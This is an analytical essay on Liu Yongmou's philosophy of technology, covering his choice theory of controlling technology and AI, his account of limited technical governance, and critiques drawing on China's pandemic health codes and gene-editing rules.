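# Liu Yongmou on choosing and restricting technology

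## Who Liu Yongmou is and the debate he joins

Liu Yongmou (刘永谋, born 1974) is a Chinese philosopher of technology and a professor in the School of Philosophy at Renmin University of China in Beijing. He writes about technocracy, or government by scientific methods and technical experts, and about whether people can control the technologies they build. His "choice theory" holds that this control depends on human will and on what people are willing to sacrifice for it. He also defends "limited technical governance", the restrained use of technical methods to improve efficiency. In recent years he has applied both positions to artificial intelligence.

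### Career, works and sources

An English profile of Liu accompanies the Berggruen Institute's *Is Technology a “Smart” Drug?* (2021), a report on two book events in Beijing. It credits him with more than 20 books and more than 140 papers in Chinese, English, Russian and German, and gives his fields as the philosophy of science, the philosophy of technology, and the study of science, technology and society. The books it lists include *The Rebellion of Technology*, *Minerva in Action*, *Epidemic Response and Technological Governance* and an early study of Michel Foucault. He still held his chair in October 2026, when the Chinese news site The Paper ran *AI越来越强，年轻人为什么越来越不敢表达自己？* (2026), about why students who talk freely among themselves go quiet in class presentations.

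His main theoretical work is 技术治理通论 (General Theory of Technical Governance), a book of more than 500 pages that Peking University Press published in 2023. That same year, Routledge published *Reconsideration of Science and Technology I: Reflection on Marx's View*, which he wrote with Liu Dachun, Wang Bolu and Ding Junqiang. Carl Mitcham and Alfred Nordmann reviewed it at length in the journal *Dao*. In 2021, Liu Yongmou published 技术有病,我没药 (Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure), a book for general readers that he wrote with three other philosophers of technology, Yang Qingfeng, Yan Hongxiu and Duan Weiwen.

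Liu makes most of his argument about government in journal papers. Liu and Tan (2023), in *数字治理的认知重构与行动导向*, apply limited technical governance to digital administration and the pandemic. Liu and Li (2024), in *有限技术治理的理论建构与时代意蕴*, set out its principles and present it as a theory that follows Marxism and serves the modernization of the Chinese state. The same major grant from China's National Social Science Fund supported both papers. Liu is therefore working within an official research programme and is unlikely to argue against it.

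The main source for the choice theory is a talk by Liu, which Nawaf al-Ahmari translated into Arabic for the platform Mana from a text on a Chinese website, as *أخلاقيات التكنولوجيا* (Technological Ethics) (Liu, 2025). The talk probably dates from about 2023, because Liu mentions a recent article of his on the methods of algorithm ethics, and Liu and Tan list an article of that description under that year. Its tone is conversational and it has passed through two languages, so it is a good guide to his position but not to his exact words. Event reports need even more caution, since the organizers chose the wording. The co-written papers are deliberately worded, but outside readers cannot tell which sentences are Liu's.

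### Do people control technology?

Philosophers of technology have long argued over whether a society can slow down, redirect or give up a technology that does harm or looks likely to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the discipline has for most of its history dealt more with the impact of technology on society and culture than with technology itself.

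Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, whatever people want. On this view, each invention prepares the way for the next, and institutions and habits adapt to them. The best-known statement of it comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. Many determinists have welcomed the direction in which they thought technology was taking society.

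Instrumentalism, or the tool view, holds that technology is a tool whose use and direction people decide. Here too, Marx is the standard figure in China, where Liu says he counts as a supporter of the tool view. Liu takes the view to imply that people can control how technology develops. This reading of Marx has a basis in *Capital*, where Marx remarks that workers needed time to learn the difference between machinery and its use by capital, and to attack the use instead of the machines. On this account, a machine that oppresses people under one set of owners could serve them under another. But the passage about the mills still counts against this reading, so "Marx as Liu reads him" is a safer label than "Marx".

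The tool view also has official backing. In July 2026, the Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* printed a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"). The word "let" turns the tool view from a description of technology into an instruction, which would be pointless if technology could only ever be a tool.

On the autonomy view, technology has become an independent force that people no longer steer. Liu's example is the American political theorist Langdon Winner, whose book *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines the many ways writers have described technology as out of human control. The autonomy view overlaps with determinism, and authors often treat them as the same, but determinism concerns what drives social change, while the autonomy view concerns whether people control technology. Someone could hold the autonomy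 view and still think that people steered technology well until recently.

Winner was interested in how people lose control of technology in practice, and his account of technocratic government describes one way this happens. *The Rule of Virtue* (Lan, Zhu and Liu, 2021) quotes at length a passage in which he describes technocrats who believe ordinary people cannot understand any crucial decision and who expect the public to accept new technology without questions. For such people, he writes, "the voice of the public can only be a kind of ignorant carping". On this account, citizens lose control because other people have stopped listening to them, which can happen even if machines have no will of their own.

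Liu offers a psychological explanation of why the autonomy view has gained ground. People easily recognize a simple technology as a tool. As technologies grow more complex, individuals find them harder to understand or command, and many conclude that technology has a life of its own. This explanation is plausible, but it does not refute the autonomy view, since people might believe that humans have lost control of technology because they actually have.

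Liu has at times sounded close to the autonomy view. According to the Berggruen Institute's report on the 2021 event, he said that an age of technology had replaced the age of science. He said that for most of history aristocrats shared the traditions of science, while people dismissed technology as low trickery, and that the two merged only in the second half of the nineteenth century. Technology then rose to challenge science for the leading place, which is the "rebellion" in his book's title. The organizers, not Liu, add in the same report that the time when people could choose whether to accept technology's conveniences may already have passed. That claim is hard to reconcile with a theory of control by choice, and it is one reason to note when Liu expressed each of his views.

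The argument continues in China, where not all Marxists hold the view that technology is simply a tool. Zhang Min, a professor of Marxism at Jilin University, discussed the question in *人工智能“技术自主性”的三重审思*, published in *Guangming Daily* in November 2026. She argues that organizations set an AI system's goals and the standards for judging it, that its training data are a product of particular historical conditions, and that its progress depends on hardware and the wider economy. These points elaborate the tool view. But Zhang also grants AI a relative independence, because designers' instructions do not cover everything a system does. A recommendation system, for example, adjusts itself to users' feedback and in doing so shapes their preferences. This is awkward for a simple tool view, which assumes that the user's wants come first and the tool serves them.

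Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher known for his critical theory of technology, tried to get past the stand-off by looking at how technologies are designed. As Liu presents him, Feenberg holds that a technology develops through the simultaneous adjustment of technical and social elements. Materials and mechanisms limit what engineers can build but leave several workable designs, and social demands help determine which one people build. On this view, technology is neither a neutral tool whose use is all that people decide nor a force that develops by itself. Liu and Tan take from Feenberg the idea that the development and application of any technology remain open, and they conclude that officials from above and the public from below both shape digital government.

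Liu illustrates the position with bicycles. The ones he remembers from childhood carried passengers and goods, so they were sturdy and had a basket and a rear seat. People now ride for sport or for outings, and bicycles have become sleeker and faster. Shared bikes cover the last kilometre between home and the metro station, and their makers aim for a plain bike that will do for a short trip. All these bicycles have much the same technical elements but serve different social purposes.

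The example shows that a technology can take different forms under different demands, which is enough to challenge strict determinism. It is weaker evidence that society can control technology, because nobody had to give anything up for the sports bicycle to appear, no powerful group stood to lose by it, and manufacturers found new buyers. Control is harder when a society would have to give up something it enjoys, or fall behind a rival, to change a technology's course. Liu's choice theory addresses these harder cases.

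The theory also had forerunners in China. Liu Baojie's (2026) history of the discipline there, *中国技术哲学的历史发展与现实理据*, lists *技术选择论* (On Technological Choice) by Chen Changshu and Yuan Deyu in 1991, a book on the controllability of technology by Sheng Guorong in 2007, and one on theories of technological autonomy by Mei Qijun in 2008. He writes that the traditional field was often caught between determinism and the theory that society constructs technology, and that recent scholars have gone back to Marx's texts for a way out. Liu Dachun, Liu Yongmou's senior colleague and co-author, is closer to him. In *现代科技的伦理反思* (Ethical Reflection on Modern Technology), Liu Dachun writes that treating science and technology as either a tool or an enslaver evades human responsibility.

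### Technocracy and its passage to China

Critics of technocracy have often treated it as a political consequence of determinism. If technology has a single best path, governing means identifying that path, which is a job for experts. Feenberg drew this conclusion in a line that Lan and colleagues cite, writing that the deterministic premises of technocracy leave no room for democracy, "whether technocracy is welcomed or abhorred". Liu rejects determinism but defends a good deal of technocracy, so he has to show that technocracy can be defended without determinism.

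Lan and colleagues find two core ideas in every version of technocracy. One is that society should run on scientific principles, technical measures and quantitative methods, and the other is that experts in science and engineering should replace politicians. A government can adopt the methods without replacing its politicians. Liu had already distinguished rule by technical experts from government by methods such as scientific management in *The Benefits of Technocracy in China* (2016), an essay for the American magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Chinese has separate terms for technocracy as a doctrine (技治主义) and for "technical governance" (技术治理), the practice of using science and technology to run society more efficiently. Other Chinese scholars also separate the two. In *技术治理*, Chen Baosheng (2025) calls technical governance a new paradigm of public management, distinct from traditional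 technocracy.

Liu adds in the 2016 essay that democracies already practise technocracy in some sectors. They readily give authority to physicians, civil engineers and the military, while fighting bitterly over the authority of climate scientists and evolutionary biologists. These examples show that every modern state depends on expertise, but not that experts should have the last word. A mayor cannot provide safe water without engineers, yet the mayor still decides how much to spend on the pipes and which district gets them first.

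The word "technocracy" is American. According to Lan and colleagues, the engineer William H. Smyth coined it to argue for a central role for scientists and engineers in government, an idea with roots in Francis Bacon, Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the economist Thorstein Veblen made an economic argument for the idea. He held that businessmen chase profit and do not understand industrial technology, so they should cede power to engineers for the sake of production. The idea found an audience during the Great Depression. In August 1932 Howard Scott, Walter Rautenstrauch, Harold Loeb and others formed a Committee on Technocracy at Columbia University to seek scientific remedies for the economic crisis, and their plans drew attention well beyond the United States.

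Some of that attention came from China. In *American technocracy and Chinese response*, Liu (2015) traces how Chinese newspapers and magazines translated the American technocrats between 1931 and 1935 and how Chinese thinkers took up the ideal. Students also carried the ideas home, including Luo Longji, who studied at Columbia in 1922 and 1923 and published articles in favour of what he called "expert politics". Liu argues that the Nationalist government in Nanjing, which he dates from 1927 to 1949, held up the administrations of Herbert Hoover and Franklin D. Roosevelt as examples of expert politics in action. Its models were therefore elected governments that made heavy use of experts, not the radical programme of Scott and his committee.

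Liu describes Chinese technocracy as a merger of Western thought with Chinese tradition, and he finds that Chinese technocrats put far more weight on increasing national power than their Western counterparts. According to his 2016 essay, Chinese intellectuals responded to the military defeats of the nineteenth century by taking up the motto of learning from the West to defeat it, and anxiety over these defeats also led to a strong faith in science. The Confucian ideal of "exalting the virtuous and the capable" had already accustomed people to the idea that rulers should be qualified by their knowledge, so an engineer in office could look like a new kind of scholar-official.

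Veblen and others had expected engineers in government to transform the political order. Liu's most interesting conclusion is that technocratic government brought no lasting change to political structures in either country, and that in China the movement left the basic regime of power intact. If he is right, both the fear that experts will quietly take over the state and the hope that they will reform it are exaggerated. But two cases are limited evidence for such a general lesson. The Nanjing government was at war with the Communists, Japan or both for much of its existence, and its technocrats might have achieved more, or done more damage, in peacetime.

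The later history in Liu's 2016 essay fits the same pattern. Under Mao Zedong, political loyalty often counted for more than engineering competence, and Liu blames the disaster of the Great Leap Forward on contempt for expertise, especially in agriculture. After 1978, Deng Xiaoping moved engineers into critical posts, and men with engineering degrees led the country for decades. But Liu writes that promotion still depends heavily on personal ties and loyalty to the party, and that it is "far from clear" how much the engineers use their technical knowledge once they reach the inner circle.

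## The argument that controlling technology is a matter of choice

In the talk that Mana published in Arabic, Liu calls his position "the theory of choice in technological control". He says that it also underlies an article he was about to publish in Tsinghua University's *Global Media Journal*. The argument has four steps:

1. The tool view, the autonomy view and Feenberg's account of design are philosophical conceptions, so no experiment or observation can prove any of them right or wrong.
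2. Supporters of the tool view and of the autonomy view really disagree about whether people can control technology.
3. The answer to that question lies in people's choices and not in technology itself.
4. It depends on whether people have the will and courage to control technology and, more importantly, on what they are ready to sacrifice to do so.

The first step is plausible for very general claims, since it is hard to imagine an observation that would show whether technology as such is a tool. But evidence bears on many narrower claims about control. Historians can check whether states have given up weapons that their rivals kept. Engineers can work out whether a company could recall an AI model after thousands of people had downloaded it. The company could not, however courageous its managers were, so whether a technology can be controlled depends partly on the technology itself.

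Liu also does not always treat determinism as beyond proof. Liu and Tan dismiss public appeals to halt the spread of ChatGPT because they think the appeals rest on a false determinist premise. The charge is odd, since anyone who asks for a halt assumes that people can bring one about. It makes more sense if by determinism they mean the belief that ChatGPT will have fixed effects on society whatever rules people adopt. They object that simply blocking such technology in government leaves open the more important question of which direction to take.

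### What control costs

Liu's main example is the smartphone. He says phones are so enjoyable that people become addicted to them, and that some ask why they need a partner when a phone is more fun. He thinks controlling the addiction essentially means controlling the sensory stimulation the phone provides. Owners can switch their phones off, but only by giving up that stimulation. On this account, people who complain that their phones rule them but would not put up with duller evenings have chosen the phone.

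The example adds to the simple tool view by showing that people can own a tool, understand it and be free to put it down, and still fail to control it because they like what it gives them. But addiction is a difficult case for a theory that relies on the will, because addiction weakens the will. In its summary of Liu's session, the Berggruen Institute's report of the 2021 event warns that obsession with technology leaves people in "unconscious passivity", a state in which they are not weighing what they would have to give up.

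The phone's owner does not decide alone, either. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, two philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, discuss young people's dependence on devices in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* (2026), a paper on what AI could do and what it should do. They blame a combination of weak self-control, indifferent parents and increasingly tempting content. Schools and parents often respond by cutting off the network or isolating the young person, but Wang and Zhang think this rarely cures the dependence. They would rather teach self-restraint and have designers build rest breaks into screens. Under these proposals, users would give up some stimulation and companies some of their users' time.

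Technology also becomes harder to restrict as it spreads. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) discusses a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. While a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about the harm it may do. Once it is widespread, they know more, but change has become expensive and the status quo has an unfair advantage in the debate. A town could easily have done without smartphones in 2008, when few residents had one. Now it would have to replace the tickets, payments and work messages that depend on them. Liu asks what people are ready to sacrifice, but while the sacrifice is still small, they do not yet know what they would gain from it.

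### The positions Liu rejects

Liu says that the ethics of technology must not become a "wholesale critique" in the manner of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher whose writings on technology have influenced many of its critics. By this he means a complete rejection of technology, which he calls unacceptable and incorrect. Part of his reason is practical. Generative AI will keep developing in any case, so philosophers should think about the form it takes.

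This is unfair to Heidegger, who said in a memorial address in 1955 that it would be foolish to attack technology blindly. He thought people could use technical devices and still keep their independence from them. His real challenge to Liu is the argument in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) that modern technology is a way of seeing everything, including people, as a stock of resources, and that the will to master technology becomes more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control. If he is right, a person who calculates how much pleasure to trade for how much control is already thinking in the way that worried him. Liu does not answer this point in the talk. Wang and Zhang take it more seriously, citing Heidegger's idea of technology as a frame that orders and controls people. They hope that intuitive, all-round judgement, which Chinese tradition associates with the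 heart, can guard against it.

Liu objects that the autonomy view easily leads people to believe they have lost control. If technology has a direction of its own, they may conclude that they can only follow it. This objection concerns the effects of the view and leaves open whether the view is true. But it fits the first step of his argument, because if people cannot decide between two conceptions on the evidence, it is reasonable to ask which one helps them act.

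This argument has some merit. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that technology may not drive history but that influential people's belief that it does has consequences. A minister who thinks a technology is unstoppable is unlikely to fund an agency to restrain it. But engineers who are sure they can always switch a system off may build one they cannot, so it still matters which belief is true.

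Co-evolution is the idea that people and machines shape each other as they develop. Liu finds the idea very logical and expects the process to continue, but he objects to taking it as a guide because the process could end in human extinction. He asks anyone who would accept that outcome when the aim of scientific progress was ever to destroy people instead of serving them, and who would look after human civilization once they were gone. He regards such acceptance as another form of the autonomy view. He argues that people should choose strategies that protect their own well-being while they evolve alongside machines, even though a "new veil of ignorance" hides what AI will become.

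His later work is consistent with this. In a paper on dependence on AI, Liu (2024) again describes people and technology as developing together, and he leaves open whether people will end up living with AI's help or losing their place to it. He proposes raising the whole population's scientific literacy, which would make better choices more likely but would not determine who makes them.

The theory allows for a world with robots. Liu says that in a society of robots nobody could firmly distinguish people from machines, and that philosophers have failed for thousands of years to define a human being. He treats the distinction as an expression of values, above all that nobody should treat a person as a machine. He says people should still keep the upper hand over technology, but he does not explain how they could do this if nobody could tell who was a person.

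### Steering technology and the official tool view

Liu thinks that ethics should steer technology towards forms that are more ethical and easier for society to accept. He says it is a mistake to see ethics mainly as a way to stop technology from doing certain things. He thinks philosophers should study new technologies in depth and offer advice that others can carry out, and he recommends "fieldwork" with engineers, policymakers and the public.

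This advice fits poorly with his emphasis on sacrifice. Steering a technology usually requires less sacrifice than forbidding it, so a philosopher who avoids bans will also avoid many of the cases in which control requires the most sacrifice. Wang and Zhang are more willing to ban technologies. They want specialists and ethicists to judge in advance which lines of AI research may continue and which should stop, and they would ban inventions that damage human nature or dignity.

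Liu describes the theory as essentially Marxist because it treats technology as a tool for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics", the Communist Party's name for its own programme. He thus returns to the tool view, which he has just said nobody can prove. This also decides what technology is for before anyone has made a choice. People could still argue about the means, but Liu does not suggest that they might choose a different end.

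The *Qiushi* commentary of July 2026 has the same starting point. Wen Ping takes from Marx the idea that machines extend human abilities and should never come to dominate people, and insists that criticizing algorithms does not mean opposing technology. The aim, in the English translation, is to "let technology return to its place as a tool". Wen Ping supports this with the classical Chinese distinction between the Way and the implement, in which an implement is fully useful only when the Way governs it.

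But Wen Ping and Liu differ on what control requires. Wen Ping calls for laws on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation. Wen Ping also wants ethics reviews from research through to use, ways to hold companies to account, and public education so that people keep their power to choose. Wen Ping does not discuss the possible downsides of these measures or who would be worse off. The commentary welcomes AI "with open arms" and ends with Xi Jinping's call to coordinate development and security, without considering that more of one may mean less of the other. Liu mentions none of these measures, but he asks what people would give up, which is the more useful question when development and security conflict.

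Wen Ping also warns that AI may come to determine who receives information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand nor question how it works. Liu's example does not cover this danger, because someone refused a loan by an algorithm cannot solve the problem by giving up a pleasure.

### Competition and unequal power

Competition could produce much the same result as a technology with a will of its own, so a determinist need not believe that technology has one. Suppose that two countries are considering a powerful but dangerous technology. From best to worst, each ranks the possible outcomes as developing it alone, both developing nothing, both developing it, and holding back alone. Whatever the other country does, each does better by developing the technology, so both develop it, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. Game theorists call this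 a prisoner's dilemma. Courage does not solve the problem, because a country that holds back alone gets its worst outcome.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made the related argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic competition pushes societies towards the technologies that make them stronger. Liu cannot dismiss this milder determinism as a philosophical conception that evidence cannot test, because researchers can study how much an advantage is worth, whether rivals can check on each other and whether past agreements have held. He also seems to accept part of it, since he says that rising global competition makes it certain that technologies such as generative AI will go on developing. If that is certain, people can choose only what form generative AI takes.

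Chinese writing on AI often calls it a tool while also treating its development as necessary. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a discussion in *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, Yang Jianlei describes AI as a new "production tool" with no consciousness or moral responsibility. He also argues that China must seize its chance to develop AI independently, and that foreign restrictions on key components can push it to find its own path. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes Chinese policy as "strategic determinism", in which officials treat AI as indispensable to social stability and economic modernization. People who call a technology a tool may still believe they have no choice about building it.

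Another difficulty with Liu's "we" is that people do not choose as one. Liu and Tan quote the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who writes in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that whether a society blocks a technology that replaces workers depends on who stands to gain and on how it distributes political power. The Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, had plenty of will and courage, and some of them lost their lives, but the government sided with the factory owners and sent in troops.

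Workers have also tried to steer technology without breaking anything. In the 1970s, employees of the British company Lucas Aerospace drew up the Lucas Plan, which proposed using their skills to make socially useful products such as medical equipment. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* mentions the plan as a lasting model of workers taking control of what they build, but the company rejected it. The workers understood the technology and made a practical proposal, as Liu recommends, but they lacked the authority to carry it out. The problem is greater at the global level. Wang and Zhang point out that humanity has no single body to decide whether AI fits its values, and that countries and companies understand those values differently.

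### Gene editing as a test

Liu does not discuss heritable gene editing in the talk, but China's restrictions on it are a good test of his theory. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced in Hong Kong that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes can pass to later generations. Health ministry rules from 2003 already forbade genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, but no criminal law dealt specifically with it. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, implanting an edited or cloned embryo has been a crime under China's Criminal Law in serious cases, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The science ministry's 2024 guidelines rule out clinical research on heritable editing but allow some laboratory research.

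This case supports Liu's claim that a society does not have to use a technology just because it exists. The method was available and a capable scientist wanted to apply it, but the state decided against it. The 2003 rules also show that an official decision achieves little without enforcement, so "will" has to include inspectors, courts and penalties.

China gave up little by restricting heritable gene editing. Few couples need it to have a healthy child, because clinics can often screen embryos instead. No large industry depended on it, and many other countries prohibited it too, so China was not falling behind an obvious rival. Generative AI, by contrast, already has a large industry and many users, and governments see it as a source of national strength. The restrictions on gene editing are therefore weak evidence that China, or any other country, could restrain AI in the same way.

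The case also complicates Liu's contrast between steering and forbidding. China steered gene editing research partly by banning one use of the technology, while leaving researchers free to pursue others, including treatments that do not affect a patient's descendants.

Liu's best reply to the argument from competition is that countries with rivals can still choose to control technology, though they may lose income or security by holding back. A country that will not accept that loss has chosen to go ahead. Rivals can also reduce the loss by agreeing to hold back together and letting each other check. He could say something similar about unequal power. The Luddites lost because the people who could have restrained the machines did not want to, so the outcome was still a matter of choice, though the workers were not the ones choosing.

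This reply defends the theory but risks making it empty. If every failure of control shows only that someone would not accept the losses involved, no evidence could count against the theory, and it would not help a government decide what to do. To avoid this, Liu would have to say in advance who would lose from a restriction, how much they would lose and who has the power to refuse it. Together with Frey's point, that would give researchers a testable prediction that restrictions tend to last when powerful groups lose little by them and to fail when those groups lose a great deal. Gene editing fits the prediction, but one case in which the losses were small cannot confirm it. Liu does not take the theory this far. When he raises the question of its practical recommendations at the end of the talk, he says that it may need further development.

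## Using technology to govern, within limits

Liu's choice theory concerns what people would give up to control a technology. His theory of limited technical governance deals with the techniques governments use to manage people, such as statistics, databases and tracking apps. Liu and Tan quote its definition from his 2023 book, *General Theory of Technical Governance*. In some fields and situations, technical means make government more efficient, and officials should use them there first and as much as they can. But they should value them as tools for efficiency, not as truth. Because modern science has limits, government by scientific methods has limits too, and society has to keep those methods under control while using them.

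Liu supports technical methods more strongly than the word "limited" suggests. Officials presume that these methods should be used, and anyone who objects has to show why the case is an exception. Liu wants the methods to benefit society, but a city could use them to detain the wrong people efficiently, and the definition doesn't say who decides what counts as a benefit.

### The belief in more data

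Liu and Tan mainly criticize computational rationality, the belief that collecting and calculating more data always yields better knowledge and decisions. They trace it to Thomas Hobbes, who imagined the state as a neutral machine, and to eighteenth-century French engineers who promoted standard metric measures to break with the old regime. Modern governments rely on statistics and algorithms in the same spirit and present the results as objective and value-free.

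Liu and Tan object that an algorithm is a simplified model of reality, so its output stays uncertain even when the software works. Its designers can also build in their own prejudices, such as when they set parameters for gender or race. More data may make government worse. Health platforms in the pandemic gathered a lot of information nobody needed, which raised costs and slowed agencies. Officials could also leave the collecting to a smart system and blame the device or a software update when something went wrong.

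To show that numbers are not neutral, they cite research by Lukas Engelmann and colleagues on epidemic models in Britain. The government at first dismissed modelling as speculation, and policymakers used the models' failure to predict the peak of infections as an excuse for doing little. Public confidence in the models fell as anxiety grew. Experts revised the models and the government ordered a lockdown, but the press and the public accepted the results as grounds for action only once the predictions matched what they already believed. This shows that politics affects when people accept a model's results, but not that it distorted the numbers. A government with more faith in calculation might have acted sooner.

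Liu and Tan still partly hold the belief they criticize. In the same part of the paper, they write that the more widely or effectively an algorithm mines data, the more accurately it describes and predicts things. They propose combining technical solutions with consultation, but do not say whom officials should consult or what should happen if those people say no.

Peng Bo (2020), in *技术治理的限度及其转型*, traces the limits of technical governance to the bureaucracy that uses it. He argues that technical methods make administrations better at what they already do well, diagnosing and treating small problems. In his view, these methods cannot fix an administration's own defects, and they help least with large-scale prevention. If he is right, they are unlikely to help much in a pandemic.

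### Excess, pretence and resistance

Liu uses three terms for what can go wrong. In excessive governance, officials impose more technical control than the task requires or people will tolerate. In pseudo-governance, they use the language of science to pursue profit or power. Anti-governance is resistance by the people they govern. Suppose a city tests everyone daily for a virus that has almost disappeared. That would be excessive governance if officials were merely overcautious, and pseudo-governance if they wanted to enrich a friend's laboratory, though outsiders may not be able to tell which. Residents who handed in someone else's sample would be practising anti-governance.

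China's pandemic health codes produced all three. Cities began introducing these phone-based passes in February 2020, and *COVID-19 and Health Code* reports that they reached more than 300 cities and at least 900 million users. Chuncheng Liu (2021) explains in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* that national standards called for four kinds of data: personal details such as name and identity number, the day's symptoms and contacts, places visited, and medical records such as test results. An algorithm turned the data into a colour, which inspectors checked at the entrances to shops, offices and housing estates.

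Under China's health code system, people with a green code could move freely. According to Shen and Wang's *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics* (2023), a yellow code barred its holder from public places and a red code required 14 days of quarantine. Hospitals also required recent negative tests. In Xi'an, a woman miscarried after a hospital refused to admit her in time because her test result had expired. This looks like excessive governance, since nobody stood to gain from turning her away and the staff were applying a rule meant to protect health.

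The clearest case of pseudo-governance came from Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Four rural banks had stopped withdrawals in April 2022, and in June depositors' health codes turned red as they travelled to the city to demand their savings. The city counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Of these, 446 were in Zhengzhou, and the rest had scanned a Zhengzhou code from elsewhere. Two senior officials had ordered the red codes without authorization. Liu and Tan say only that "some local departments" broke the rules, and don't name a city.

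Other officials tried to use the codes to promote good behaviour. In September 2020 Suzhou added a "civility code" to its health app. Global Voices' *A Chinese city withdraws ‘civility code’ following online criticism* (2020) reports that residents started with 1,000 points, lost some for jaywalking or drunk driving, and earned more by volunteering. Liu and Tan call this kind of expansion a slippery slope, a phrase they take from the legal scholar Guo Chunzhen. Yet they would accept a civility code as an innovation if officials used it only to improve public services. Deducting points for jaywalking does not seem to meet that condition.

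People also cheated. Liu and Tan mention counterfeit codes that worked offline and imitated the moving display of a real one. The 38 people whom Chuncheng Liu and two assistants interviewed in the spring of 2020 described simpler tricks, mainly showing an old screenshot. Some only wanted to avoid a slow app and a long queue. One student with a chronic cough lied about her symptoms because she doubted that the algorithm could tell her cough from COVID-19. The sample was small and young, but it suggests that "anti-governance" covers very different behaviour, since a faster app would have satisfied the people in the queue, while the student needed a way to explain her cough to someone.

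Many people still accepted the codes as a condition of going out. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Evaluation of Digital Governance Technologies by Social Media Users*, analysed posts about the codes on Weibo, a Chinese social network, from 2020 to 2022 and found a neutral to positive tone. Censors remove posts from Weibo, so the result probably understates the anger. A fair criticism has to distinguish the use people accepted from abuse of the codes.

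### Who enforces the limits

Liu and Tan propose three directions for digital government. They want digital experts, who know the technology, to work with governance experts, who know the theory of managing people, and with officials, who know local conditions. They would limit the power of both officials and experts. They also want governments to separate governing from manipulating. The first proposal does not include the public, although elsewhere in the paper Liu and Tan want citizens to help design and run smart cities.

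Liu and Tan make a good case for restraining experts. Experts have interests of their own and often know little outside their field, so with too much power they may make bad decisions or benefit themselves. The Zhengzhou affair supports this, as Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) lists an executive of a big data company among the five people punished. Liu and Tan call for laws on personal data and institutional constraints, but they do not say which body should hold experts or officials to the limits.

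Rules alone did not protect the depositors. *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19* recounts that official notices had already barred agencies from using pandemic data for other purposes. When reporters asked who had turned the codes red, provincial offices referred them to one another and then to the city, according to a Chinese investigation that the newsletter ChinAI translated. The city's discipline authorities acted only after the story made national headlines. A lawyer told Sixth Tone that the punishments were internal to the Communist Party and left legal liability undecided.

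Three weeks later it seemed to happen again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) describes nine depositors who told reporters that their codes had turned red although they had not left their home cities. Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade. That may have been true, but depositors could not check it, and computational rationality makes such an excuse easy to accept.

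In Suzhou, too, the restraint came from outside the administration. Residents complained online, and the city backed down within days. Sixth Tone's *Suzhou Backtracks on 'Civility Code' for Monitoring Residents* quotes an official who spoke of "slight misunderstandings" and promised that nobody would have to take part. An editorial in the state-run China Daily, *Vanity app goes against modern governance* (2020), then sided with the critics. So limits can hold in China when an abuse is visible, many people are angry and higher authorities have no reason to defend it. They would be harder to enforce against a less visible abuse or one that Beijing wanted.

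Liu and Tan write that digital government must understand, tolerate and control resistance, which they call anti-governance. Tolerance is a real concession, since many officials would see resistance only as disobedience. But if "control" extends to complaints and protests, officials could suppress the kind of objections that exposed the abuses in Zhengzhou and Suzhou.

Other Chinese scholars rely on law or politics for enforcement. Shen and Wang find that the data protection law limits collection to a "minimum scope" without defining it, and that people with a wrong code had no clear remedy. They propose a national act with published rules for changing a code's colour and a right of redress. Guo Chunzhen and Yong Qi, in *从嵌入到融合*, want law to keep its basic role when governments combine it with technology. Zhang Haizhu and Li Zhixin, in *算法治理逻辑预设中的悖论与范式变革*, argue that algorithmic government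 hides political choices and should return to political control. These proposals fill a gap in Liu's theory, though a law also needs courts willing to rule against officials.

Even good laws might fail to cover some of the people who used the power. Patricia Thornton (2023) describes how the pandemic shifted authority to urban subdistricts and neighbourhood organizations that operate just outside the formal state. A law that limits only officials therefore does little to restrain a neighbourhood volunteer who decides whom to let through the gate.

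### Trusting the experts to restrain themselves

Liu's earlier work relies more on the quality of the people in charge. His 2016 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology* distinguishes radical technocrats from moderate ones. The radicals tried to remake human life and produced the disasters of central planning. Moderates practise what the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal social engineering", in which they introduce a limited reform, study the results and adjust. Liu thinks a soft technocracy of this kind would be more progressive for China than Western proposals that consider only democratic institutions and ignore the country's history.

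Liu argues that technocracy is "a better and fairer use of power than any other hierarchical system". He sees the realistic alternative in China as rule by ideology and personal connections, and he complains that irrational political decisions are all too common there. He adds that technocracy could raise the standing of intellectuals, whom the state oppressed between 1949 and 1978. This is a reasonable case for consulting engineers on projects such as dams. But because Liu compares technocracy only with other hierarchies, he cannot show that it is better than a system in which voters can remove those in power.

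The health codes also fit his moderate model poorly. According to Chuncheng Liu, almost every Chinese city had one by the end of March 2020, less than two months after the first appeared. An emergency may justify that speed, but moving that fast leaves little time to try a reform on a small scale first. Piecemeal engineering also requires that people feel free to report when a reform has failed.

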